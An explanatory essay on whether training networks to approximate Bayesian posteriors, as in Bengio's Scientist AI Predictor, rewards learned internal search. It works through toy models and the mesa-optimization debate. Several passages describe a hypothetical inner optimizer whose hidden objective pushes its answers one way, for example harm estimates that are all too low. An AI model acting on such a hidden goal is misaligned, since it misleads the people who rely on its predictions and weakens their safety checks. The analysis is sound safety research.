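# Whether training a network to approximate Bayesian posteriors rewards internal search and planning

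## Posteriors, trained inference networks and internal search

Bayesian inference revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses using data. The calculation must include every hypothesis, and most problems outside textbooks have far too many. Researchers therefore train neural networks on large numbers of artificial inference problems, until a network can map data and a question directly to an approximate answer. This practice, called amortized inference, does most of the computation once, during training, instead of for every question.

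How such a network computes its answers is an open question. It may rely on a large stock of learned associations. Training may also have produced an internal search procedure that generates hypotheses, rates them and keeps those that rate well. In that case, the ratings might reward something other than accuracy. This possibility matters for the Scientist AI proposal, a current plan for safe AI from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, because the plan relies on a predictor trained to approximate Bayesian answers.

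### A coin with three possible biases

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Before any toss the three values are equally likely, and these probabilities of one third each are the prior. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data, which for the 0.2 coin is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

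| Chance of heads | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Posterior × chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.032 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.128 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The last column adds up to 0.60, which is the chance of heads on the next toss. This average over the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability, is the posterior predictive. (Where the difference does not matter, "posterior" refers to both the probabilities of the hypotheses and the averaged answer.) The average is lower than the observed frequency of heads, two in three, and much lower than 0.8, the answer from the most likely hypothesis. The 0.8 coin is only about one percentage point more probable than the fair coin, so predicting from it alone ignores more than half of the posterior probability.

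In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a safety reason for averaging over explanations. Suppose two explanations fit the evidence equally well and only one implies that some action is harmful. A system that settles on one explanation may report no danger, while the posterior predictive, which averages over both, still assigns harm a probability of about one half.

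### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

A network can learn the figure of 0.60 without anyone calculating it. A program draws one of the three coins at random, tosses it four times and gives the network the first three results. The network outputs a probability that the fourth toss is heads. Its penalty, the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual fourth result. The training data don't include the coin's bias.

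In a million such rounds, about 95,000 begin with heads, heads, tails, and about 57,000 of those continue with heads. The network receives the same input in all 95,000, so it must give the same output in all of them. Write p for the true share of heads among them, which is the posterior predictive, and q for the network's output. The average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and setting its derivative to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only at q = p. With p at 0.60, an output of 0.60 costs 0.673 per round on average. The observed frequency of two thirds costs 0.682, and 0.8 costs 0.776.

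Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, studied networks fitted to data sampled from a chosen prior, which they named prior-data fitted networks (prior-fitted networks for short). They gave a general proof that such a network's average log loss over datasets drawn from the prior equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's output. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they agree, so the posterior predictive is the unique best output. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) restates this result and calls the expected divergence that remains after training the amortization error.

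The result concerns the network's outputs and does not specify how the network computes them. It also does not guarantee that a given network will reach the optimum. For that, some setting of the weights must produce the right answer for every dataset, and training must find that setting. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), which discusses the same training method in cognitive science, says its authors know of no theorem guaranteeing that training reaches the optimum, though trained networks often come close to exact inference in practice.

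The method's advantage is speed. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the trained network as itself a learning algorithm: it takes in a dataset and returns predictions without any further change to its weights. In one test on random smooth functions, Müller and colleagues found their network more than 200 times faster than a standard method that picks one best guess, and at least 1,000 times faster than a sampler that draws a new set of hypotheses for each dataset. The network was also more accurate than both. Because the sampler was less accurate than the network, it is a poor standard for measuring the network's remaining error.

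Hülskamp and colleagues built a stricter comparison. They generated data from small random neural networks and ran 24 sampling chains on every dataset. The sampler now beat the trained network by a small margin, which was larger for dataset sizes that had been rare in training. In their wider experiments, some of the error persisted in larger models. Part of any such shortfall, called the amortization gap, arises because one shared network replaces inference fitted to each dataset. The network does worse on rare sizes because the loss is an average, so an error on a rare dataset adds almost nothing to it and training does little to correct the error.

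### When the hypotheses are combinations

In a larger version of the coin example, a sealed box of sixty switches, each up or down, replaces the coin. Together, the switches' positions determine the chance that a lamp lights when someone presses a given button. A hypothesis is one setting of all sixty switches, so there are 2⁶⁰ hypotheses, a little over a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion settings a second would need about 36 years to compute one exact answer.

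If each switch left a separate trace in the data, sixty small calculations could replace the large one, so size alone does not make the problem intractable. It becomes hard when the switches interact, because the evidence about one switch then depends on the positions of the others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. It is easy to state how likely grass is to be wet when it rains, but working out how likely rain is when the grass is wet requires summing over snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of causes that the question left out.

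A program can still generate training data for the box easily, by setting the switches at random, pressing some buttons and recording the lamp. The method of Müller and colleagues requires only samples from the prior, and the exact posterior predictive still minimizes the log-loss. But nobody can compute that target to check the network against it, and a network of realistic size may be unable to compute it either. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare the situation to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although perfect play is computationally out of reach.

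For three tosses of the coin, a network only needs to store a table of four answers. No such table is possible for the box, so some part of the computation must determine which settings to consider. This is why it is plausible that the network may use search.

### What would have to be found inside a network

The four-answer table is the simplest example of a direct mapping. Since the order of the tosses does not matter, a network can count the heads and return 0.27, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.73 for none, one, two or three of them. Its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, would contain a count and an answer but nothing that represents the three coins. Direct mappings can be much more complex. A network trained on the box might hold thousands of regularities, each linking a pattern of lamp flashes to the likely position of a switch, and apply them all in parallel. It would still be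 a direct mapping if nothing in it represented a candidate that later computation could reject.

Iterative refinement is the repeated improvement of one provisional answer. For the box, a network could keep a probability for each of the sixty switches and repeatedly adjust it based on the other fifty-nine. To show that a network does this, an investigator would have to read a rough answer from an early layer and better ones from later layers. That improvement alone would be weak evidence, since separate computations could produce it. The investigator would also have to overwrite the rough answer during the computation and see the later answers change accordingly.

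Internal search requires more machinery, because the network must generate candidates, score them and use the scores to choose which to keep. It would have to represent particular switch settings and a quantity that ranks them, the internal score. An intervention can again test for this. If an experimenter raises the score of a bad setting, the network should keep that setting and answer accordingly; if nothing changes, the supposed score was a by-product. A network that computed the likelihoods of all three coins in parallel and averaged them would have candidates and scores, but it would discard nothing. It would be enumerating, which stops being possible at roughly the point where search would become useful.

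Planning is search over sequences of steps, with each sequence judged by its outcome. Determining whether a conjecture follows from certain axioms could require planning, because an early lemma may be worth proving only for what it makes provable later. A network would show signs of planning if it represented later steps before settling on the first, and if its first step changed when someone altered the predicted end point.

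The borders between these are not sharp. Refinement that repeatedly adjusts a single guess to raise its score is close to a search with one candidate. Evidence for planning can also mislead, because a network that predicts a chess player's next move may have to work out the player's plan, and the goal in that plan belongs to the player. Search can also take place outside the network, in ordinary program code or in written chains of reasoning, where people can read it. Bengio and colleagues want to add such run-time reasoning to their system. The harder question is about search inside the network, which no one wrote or can read directly.

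### The Scientist AI proposal

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain what makes an AI system dangerous by dividing agency into intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness. They propose building a system with a great deal of intelligence, few means to act and no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version whose core is the Predictor, a network trained from scratch to give the posterior probability of statements in natural language. Before training, a process called contextualization rewrites the data so that "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source claimed it, and the truth of the claim becomes an unknown to infer. A separate learned component, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts or arguments for the Predictor to weigh. A guardrail withholds answers when the Predictor's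 estimate of the harm from releasing them is too high. The training is also consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what the network's deployed answers bring about in the world. The design is incomplete, since the paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. In March 2026, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described the work as under way at LawZero, the organisation building the system.

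A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no freedom in its answers, so it could not use them to steer anyone. Bengio and colleagues grant that the posterior is in general intractable, so any real Predictor will deviate from it, and the plan depends largely on where the deviations come from. Wider safety margins can absorb many scattered errors, but errors produced by a search with a goal of its own could all lean the same way, for example as a run of harm estimates that are all too low. Bengio and colleagues address this objection by name in the 2026 paper, and part of their answer is a theorem that bounds, under stated assumptions, the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor.

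### Three questions and four views

Arguments about the Predictor often conflate three questions: whether search would lower the loss, whether training would produce search, and whether that search would pursue an objective other than accuracy. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others.

Whether search would lower the loss depends on the problem and on how much computation the network has. Search would not help with the coin, because four stored answers are already perfect, but it might help with the box if the switches interact strongly enough and the network has enough computation for the extra steps.

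Training might never find an internal search procedure, even if one would predict better. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and a partly formed search procedure may predict no better than none.

The question about objectives arises because the loss acts on the final probabilities and doesn't specify the internal score. The ideal score for a switch setting would be its prior probability times its likelihood. Even with that score, the network would have to average over the settings its search kept, since returning only the highest-scoring one would repeat the mistake of answering 0.8 for the coin. But training could also produce a search that uses a proxy, a quantity that correlated with the training objective during training but isn't identical to it. A trained network, or a part of one, that searches for what scores high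 on an internal objective is called an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Most proxies one can think of would only make it wrong about some boxes. The alarming case is a network whose internal score favours certain outcomes in the world and whose answers can influence those outcomes.

There are four views on whether training an inference network rewards internal search and whether that search would be harmful. The first is that inference over very many hypotheses rewards search so strongly that a capable enough network will learn to search internally. The second is that trained inference can do without internal search, because direct mappings and refinement can do much of the inference and explicit procedures outside the network can do the rest. The third is that learned search would have its own objectives, because training selects for good outputs but doesn't determine what the search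 is for. The fourth, which Bengio and his co-authors defend, is that a disinterested predictor's search, if it arose at all, would stay harmless, because training doesn't reward effects on the world and a harmful pattern of errors would have to arise by accident.

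## The case that inference over many hypotheses rewards learned search

The main argument for the first view comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) about when machine learning produces inner optimizers. They wrote mostly about reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, and noted that image classifiers do not in general search for anything. Their reasoning doesn't depend on actions, though. A reader of the forum version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, pointed out that a pure predictor could also become an inner optimizer if its training data were varied enough. The reader worried that AI developers would overlook this because it is counterintuitive.

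### Optimizing in training or on each case

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves a set of candidates. Singling out one setting of the box with sixty switches takes sixty bits. They hypothesize that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the trained network itself. Training can supply bits by tuning the weights to encode a good response to each case, and the network can supply them by searching while it works on a case.

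A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would add nothing. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions for that approach, and the best programs of 2019 relied on a hand-written tree search, guided by a neural network, to explore possible continuations. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of cases. A tuned heuristic has to work in every case that comes up, while a search only has to find a good answer for the current one, and it can do so even when that case is unlike any in training.

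Each dataset is a separate case for an inference network. If the box has sixty buttons, each press produces one of 120 possible records (which button was pressed and whether the lamp lit), and forty presses can produce more than 10⁸³ different sequences of records. Almost every dataset the network receives will therefore be new to it. Computing the prior and likelihood of a candidate setting takes little work, but finding settings worth evaluating is hard.

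Search would help with the log loss if a few settings held most of the posterior. If twenty settings held 95 percent of it, a network that found those twenty, weighted each by its prior times its likelihood, and averaged their predictions would come within five percentage points of the exact posterior predictive. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, regard such concentration as typical and compare inference to finding needles in a haystack, but they conclude that the search should be amortized in training. After three or four button presses, though, the posterior for the box is still spread over an astronomical number of settings, so no short list represents it and searching for the best ones would gain little. The argument is strongest for questions with a lot of evidence.

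Two more of the paper's conditions bear on the Scientist AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping tasks narrow to make inner optimizers less likely, but the Predictor has to handle any statement in natural language. They also suspect that a system able to reason about people, who often optimize, could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. One of the authors conceded in the forum discussion that this second suggestion is speculative. A reader there replaced "optimization" with "photosynthesis" and got an obvious falsehood, since reasoning about photosynthesis doesn't make a system photosynthesize. Replacing it with "arithmetic" gave a "maybe". Arithmetic seems the closer comparison, because it and optimization are both computations.

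### A toy model of varied cases

Hubinger and colleagues put the argument about variety into a small model. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. There are N kinds of case, and each needs a completely different policy, or way of responding. Building a search that contributes x bits to every case costs f(x) from the budget. Training spends the rest on tuning, divided equally over the N kinds. The model assumes that training picks the x that maximizes the total applied to each case,

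(P − f(x))/N + x, with f(x) no larger than P.

Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N. Adding one bit of tuning for each kind of case always uses N bits of the budget, so adding more search is worthwhile as long as the next bit of search uses fewer than N.

The paper doesn't specify f. As an example, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x²/16, so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the one before. The best x is then 8N, up to a maximum of 40, where f(x) equals P.

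| Kinds of case (N) | Budget spent on search | Search per case (x) | Tuning per case | Total per case | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 96 | 104 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 9 | 41 | 25 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1 |

Search is a minor addition when there is only one kind of case, but it takes up the whole budget when there are five or more. The threshold of five depends on the cost curve chosen here. The general pattern comes from dividing by N, which shrinks the contribution of tuning towards zero but does not change the contribution of search.

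Much therefore depends on N, which counts the kinds of case that have nothing in common and can be far smaller than the number of datasets. A reader of the forum version objected that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with a single way of predicting. Similarly, in the box, a single regularity linking a pattern of flashes to one switch could serve billions of datasets. If a thousand cases share four policies, N should be 4. Experiments can measure how much training tasks must differ before a network learns a general procedure.

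The model also assumes that the work needed to build a search does not grow with N. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is a general algorithm that stays much the same wherever it runs. A forum reader called this "blatantly false", because an efficient search needs knowledge of its domain. Some logic puzzles that are intractable in general become easy when their clauses have a special form, but only for a solver that exploits the form. One author replied that the work would indeed vary, though probably less than the amount of optimization each environment needs. The reader's point would apply to the box if the best order for trying switches differed between families of datasets. The network would then have to learn each order separately, and f would grow with N.

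According to a footnote in the paper, x has a ceiling because a network can do only so much computation per case. This ceiling can change the result substantially. If the network in the example could manage only ten bits of search per case, those would take up 6.25 and the other 93.75 would go to tuning, however large N became. The ceiling might be low for a fixed-depth network.

Measurements from board games support the core of the model. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, using a neural network and a hand-written tree search. On the largest board, ten times more computation in training could replace about fifteen times more computation during play, with no loss of strength. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation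 during play than in training. Jones's eventual explanation, which is close to the toy model's, is that optimization during play has to deal with only one position, while optimization in training has to cover the whole distribution of positions.

Training can also replace search, which helps the opposing view. With enough training, Jones's programs could manage with almost no search, down to a tree of a single position. How much training this would take on larger problems is harder to say. The computation needed to train a perfect player rose about sevenfold with each step in board size, or more than 100,000-fold from the smallest board to the largest, but these players used tree search throughout, so the figures don't show how much a network alone would need. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, and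 credits the trade-off between training and search to Jones's work on Hex. People wrote the search in all these programs, so the results bear on how useful search is but leave open whether a network would learn to search.

### Short programs and long tables

The other main argument in the 2019 paper would hold even without variety. Training tends to favour simple functions, partly because developers penalize large weights or make parts of a network share them, and partly because neural networks seem to be biased towards simple functions anyway. A network of limited size also has to store its behaviour compactly. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is a compact way to store complicated behaviour. Their example is a network that must output a path through a maze. Storing a path with 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits. A routine that solves any maze is the same length whatever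 the maze's size, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a general maze solver from training on one maze.

A table of answers for the box would need more than 10⁸³ entries. The alternative is a rule that computes the lamp's chances from a switch setting, plus a loop that proposes settings and keeps those that score highly under the rule. A programmer might well fit both on a page. On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger compared this to a programmer's choice between storing a function's results, which takes space but makes each call fast, and recomputing them every time, which saves space but takes longer.

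The realistic alternative to search is a large collection of heuristics, each covering a great many cases, so comparing search with a lookup table overstates its advantage. In the forum discussion, one reader claimed that a big enough model with enough training could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks with heuristics alone. Another replied with a game built on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a number without a usable pattern. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, the function scrambles the string after every turn, and the first bit of the final result decides the winner. Experience with earlier games doesn't help, so good play seems to require trying out continuations. The first reader agreed about this game and restricted the claim to realistic tasks, but could not define them.

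A Bayesian version of the game shows that search also has limits. Suppose a program draws a string of ten As and Bs at random and reveals only its scrambled form, and the task is to determine whether the string began with an A. Only one of the 1,024 possible strings fits, and checking each one takes a single run of the function. A network could store all 1,024 answers in a table or try strings until one matched. With sixty letters, the table would be too large to store and the search would take too long, because a string with one wrong letter scores no better than a random guess and so can't guide the next try. Learned search would be useful on problems between these extremes, where heuristics are not enough but a partly correct candidate still scores better than a wrong one. The box could be such a problem if its switches interact in small groups. A search could set the switches for which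 the evidence is clear, then try combinations of the others.

Search can shorten the description of a solution, but it takes longer to run. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect pressure for short descriptions to favour inner optimizers and pressure for speed to work against them. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be an inner optimizer. They also expect memory that carries intermediate results forward to help search, because it gives the network longer to compute. A hand-written search around the network should reduce the benefit of a learned one, because it already does some of the work.

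The inference networks described so far answer in a single pass, which limits how long they can compute. In the usual designs, each layer has its own weights, so a loop that a programmer writes once would have to be repeated across layers. This repetition undoes some of the compression, so the compression argument is weaker for these networks than for computer programs.

### One page of rules and a large network

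The comparison with Go in the Scientist AI proposal, a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, also bears on compression, although the paper uses it for another purpose. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fill one page of code, but playing at human level or better takes a comparatively large network. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but predicting a molecule's properties from them takes large networks or simulations that need a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues suspect that this gap between a model of the world and the computation needed to use it is general.

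They conclude that developers should train the world model and the inference network separately. The world model is small, so a modest amount of real data can identify it. It can then generate as much artificial data as the inference network needs. They argue that AlphaGo became superhuman this way because the rules of Go could supply games that no human had played, whereas a network that only imitated experts would at best have matched them.

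The same gap can support the case for learned search. If the rules of Go fit on a page, then everything else in the large network is, in principle, a consequence of those rules, which a program could work out again when needed. The shortest description of excellent Go play is therefore roughly the rules plus a search over moves, though the search would take a great deal of time to run. A training process that favoured short descriptions and allowed enough computation per question would have a shorter alternative to storing all the consequences. The artificial data would also help, because they would all come from a compact world model, and a network that had recovered this model would have what it needed to score its own candidates.

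History partly supports this reading. DeepMind (2017) described how AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned by combining its network with a powerful search algorithm, so the strength of these systems did not come from large networks alone. But the search was ordinary code outside the network, and Bengio and colleagues propose a comparable process to refine the Predictor's answers at run time. As long as that outside search works well, the network gains less from learning to search internally.

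The 2025 paper also describes a pressure that would reduce the need for internal search. In its design, the inference network helps to estimate how well each theory explains the data. The network will tend to underrate theories whose consequences take too much computation for it to work out, so the system will come to favor theories that take little computation to use. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the way chemists rely on approximations instead of solving the equations of quantum physics for every molecule. A system with many such approximations would face fewer questions that require a long search, though some would remain because each approximation holds only within its own domain.

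### From benefit to gradient descent

The argument that search would be useful is a good one for problems where the posterior is concentrated, candidates are easy to judge, heuristics have little shared structure to exploit, and the network has computation to spare. On these problems, a network with a suitable internal search would have a lower loss than an equally large network without it. The toy model also assumes that training picks the best x, but gradient descent takes small steps and may never reach it.

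Hubinger and colleagues discuss this as reachability. Training can produce a network that searches only if performance improves more or less steadily along some path to it. They point out that such a path may not exist, since much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. The toy model can illustrate this if the first 60 bits spent on search achieve nothing and further bits improve search along the same curve as before. With the same budget of 100 bits and ten kinds of case, tuning alone gives 10 bits per case, while spending the whole budget on search gives about 25. But once 60 bits have gone to search, the total falls to 4 bits per case, so a process that accepts only improvements would stay at 10.

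According to the paper, greater model capacity should make search easier to learn, since it widens the range of algorithms that training can find. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger added that a very large network contains an enormous number of smaller ones at the start of training, and one of these could already resemble a search. He also argued that continuing to train a network after it fits its data selects for simpler solutions, and so perhaps for search. That reasoning applies less clearly to inference networks, whose simulated data never run out. Hubinger said he did not know how much room a search takes up in a network's weights and had no strong results showing that training favours one. He guessed that most systems of the time contained none. *Searching for Search*, a later forum post, expresses more doubt, saying that researchers have little idea which algorithms to expect in neural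 networks and no settled account of what "search" covers.

The 60 wasted bits are an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero. A network that usually settles on one value for an ambiguous switch might do slightly better by carrying two values forward and weighing them against the data, and better still with four. Each step would lower the loss, so gradient descent could follow this path. The argument from benefit can't establish whether real networks have such a path.

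## The case that trained inference can do without internal search

On the second view, a network without a search procedure would usually predict about as well as one with it, so it matters less whether gradient descent can find such a procedure. People amortize inference to avoid searching at query time, and where some search is still worthwhile, ordinary program code can run it outside the network.

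### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written for the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge drew the distinction behind much of this view. A direct optimizer works on each problem as it arrives. Given a chess position, it builds a tree of possible continuations and picks the move that scores best. With more time, it can look further ahead. An amortized optimizer trains on many problems paired with good solutions and learns a function from problems to solutions. When a new problem arrives, it only evaluates that function.

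In Bayesian inference the two can have the same goal. Let x be a dataset and λ a list of numbers describing an approximate posterior, such as one probability for each switch in the box. Let D(λ, x) measure how far that approximation is from the exact posterior. Direct optimization finds, separately for every x,

λ*(x) = the λ that minimizes D(λ, x).

Amortized optimization trains a network f with weights φ, and finds once

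φ* = the φ that minimizes the average of D(f_φ(x), x) over many datasets.

The search is the minimization over λ, which is unnecessary once the network is trained. Millidge says the main difficulty is obtaining the solved problems to learn from. Prior-fitted networks avoid this by training on simulated outcomes.

With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to its current problem, while an amortized optimizer arrives at the Bayesian posterior over the solutions in its training data. This handicaps the amortized optimizer in chess, where it has to see millions of games, while a tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation. For a predictor, the posterior is the goal, so extra computation goes into approximating it. Millidge doubts, however, that such networks can generalize far beyond their training data, which a scientific predictor would often have to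 do.

A reader of *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a forum summary of Beren's post, had trouble separating the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation from Hubinger and colleagues' framework, because a direct optimizer sounded "almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer". The definitions overlap, since both describe a system that searches for whatever scores high on an objective. But a mesa-optimizer has to be produced by training, so a hand-written chess search is a direct optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer.

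The overlap also shows that calling training "amortized" doesn't settle whether the trained network searches. Another reader of the summary imagined a learner that can only run a standard search algorithm or do something random, and that keeps whichever fits the data better. Its training would be amortized, but the result would be a search. Millidge accepts the point. In a postscript, Conjecture's post frames the danger of mesa-optimizers as whether amortized training will produce a direct optimizer inside the network, and calls this "definitely a possibility". Millidge's doubts rest mainly on architecture, because a pass through a fixed number of layers leaves little room for loops and branches. Amortization therefore removes the search that developers would otherwise run, but showing that training won't produce one inside the network requires other arguments.

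### What a search has to get right

The forum reader who defended heuristics against the 2019 paper also disputed its claim that search copes well with new cases. The reader argued that search does so only if the system can accurately determine the available options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. In Bayesian inference, the options are hypotheses, the consequences are what each hypothesis predicts, and the value is the prior times the likelihood.

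Suppose the data on a box leave only two settings worth considering, A and B. They fit the data equally well, but A had four times the prior probability of B, so their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. When someone presses the next button, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The exact probability that it lights is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A direct mapping learned from similar boxes outputs 0.65.

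| Method | Answer | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Search without errors | 0.74 | 0.573 |
| Direct mapping | 0.65 | 0.592 |
| Search that never lists B | 0.90 | 0.677 |
| Search that ignores the prior when scoring | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Search that predicts 0.5 instead of 0.9 under A | 0.42 | 0.784 |

Each faulty search makes a single mistake and does worse than the mapping. A search with a smaller mistake would still beat the mapping here if its answer were between 0.65 and about 0.82.

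The reader's evidence came from games. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so it knew for certain which moves it could make and what they would do. Developers built systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft without AlphaZero's kind of search, and those systems' skill seemed to come mostly from training. The reader conceded that their networks might have searched internally without anyone being able to tell. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, weakens the contrast with AlphaZero because it plans with a model it has learned, although its developers also hand-coded its search.

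The box is closer to chess, because a network that recovered the short program behind its data could score the settings well. Questions in natural language are much less favourable to search. There is no complete list of explanations for a news report, and it is hard to infer how likely the report would be under each one. Millidge similarly observed that direct optimization struggles with very many options, a lot of chance and much hidden information, though the gap was narrowing and most practical systems combined both methods. Training would also correct some of a search's errors, because they raise the loss. The three requirements therefore count against internal search mainly in domains that the network models badly.

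### A fixed budget and an average score

The compression argument for search assumes that training favours short descriptions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, another forum post, argues that this confuses gradient descent with human programmers, who like short programs because their time is scarce. Its extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort may be the shortest sorting program, but for ten items it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

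A deep network can do only a fixed amount of computation. In the post's example, it has at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training favors the best approximate answer the network can compute within those limits, and every candidate it evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better direct mapping from inputs to answers.

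In the box example, a network able to score 1,000 settings in one pass could gain about ten of the sixty bits it needs by picking the best one. The other fifty have to come from choosing which 1,000 settings to score. A learned mapping that can make that choice has already done most of the inference. Searching among the 1,000 may still be worthwhile, but it supplies only a small part of the information needed.

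The post concedes that training may well produce search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose version of the compression argument the post criticizes, objected more broadly that efficient searches don't try every option. Wentworth argued that human problem solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and that a network could learn these techniques once and use them everywhere because they work on so many problems. A reply in the same discussion called such reasoning "not very search-like". An extreme example of reasoning without search is Gauss–Jordan elimination, a textbook method that solves linear equations without trying any candidate solutions.

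The disagreement is partly about what counts as search. The worry about inner optimizers depends on whether an internal score decides the outcome, which can happen with a dozen well-chosen hypotheses as easily as with a million. The budget argument makes large internal searches unlikely but is much weaker against small ones.

Log loss is averaged over queries, so rare queries contribute little to it, even if they are intractable in the worst case. Suppose shortcuts are as good as a search on 95 percent of queries and add 0.20 to the log loss on the rest. This raises the average by 0.010. If making room for a search removed that penalty but raised the loss on the common queries by 0.011, the average would be slightly worse and training would keep the shortcuts. The formal accuracy argument for the Predictor has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues note that their guarantee concerns the distribution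 of queries, so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

This argument weakens as networks grow. Once the shortcuts are nearly perfect on common queries, most of the avoidable loss comes from the other 5 percent, and a larger network can add a search with little harm to the shortcuts.

### When a few numbers are enough

Sometimes the posterior depends on the data only through a few summary numbers, and then even an infinite set of hypotheses may not call for a search. Suppose a coin's chance of heads, θ, can be anything between 0 and 1. A common choice of prior is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

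θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1),

where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. The likelihood of h heads and t tails in a given order is θ^h (1 − θ)^t. Multiplying the two gives

θ^(a+h−1) (1 − θ)^(b+t−1),

which is again a Beta distribution, with a + h in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its mean is the probability of heads on the next toss:

(a + h) / (a + b + h + t).

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every value of θ is equally likely at the start, and after heads, heads, tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is 3/5. A network can compute this with two counts and a division, without representing any particular value of θ. A thousand tosses can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, but the prediction depends only on the number of heads, which has just 1,001 possible values.

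If the result of each press depends only on the switches and the button, the order of the presses doesn't matter. The evidence from the box can then also be summarized in 120 counts, which record how often the lamp lit and how often it stayed dark for each of the sixty buttons. For forty presses, this reduces more than 10⁸³ possible sequences to roughly 10³⁸ possible sets of counts. But when the switches interact, no simple formula leads from the counts to the answer, so the sum over 2⁶⁰ settings remains. A short summary makes search unnecessary only if the posterior, or a close enough approximation, can also be computed from it with little computation. For the box, repeatedly adjusting sixty probabilities might come close enough, depending on how strongly the switches interact.

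### Search outside the network

For questions where neither a formula nor a good approximation exists, developers can put the search outside the network. In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor can answer directly in one pass or with the help of the Explainer, which proposes a small set of hidden statements, sometimes with a structure such as a chain of argument. The Predictor supplies probabilities for these statements, and the system uses them to draw each statement as true or false. It then asks the Predictor for the answer given the results, and repeats this for several draws. If zₖ stands for the results of draw k and there are K draws, the averaged answer to whether y holds, given x, is

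(1/K) × [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_K)],

where Q is the Predictor's probability.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, after a newspaper reports a crack in it. When someone has made a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the truth of that claim among its hidden statements, so here it includes "the bridge has a crack". Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.7, and closure a probability of 0.9 if there is a crack and 0.2 if there isn't. Over many draws, the average closure probability approaches 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. An average of ten draws is typically off by about 0.10, and an average of a hundred by about 0.03. A direct answer might have been 0.50, because the network had to process the report and its implications in a single pass.

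Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as a separate source of truth. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, averaging over any hidden statement would give the same answer, and an irrelevant proposal about the newspaper's logo would only waste time. A real Predictor is inconsistent, so good proposals can improve its answers and bad ones can distort them. The Explainer is also a trained network, so part of the search could move into its weights, but its proposals are still sentences that people can read and the Predictor can check.

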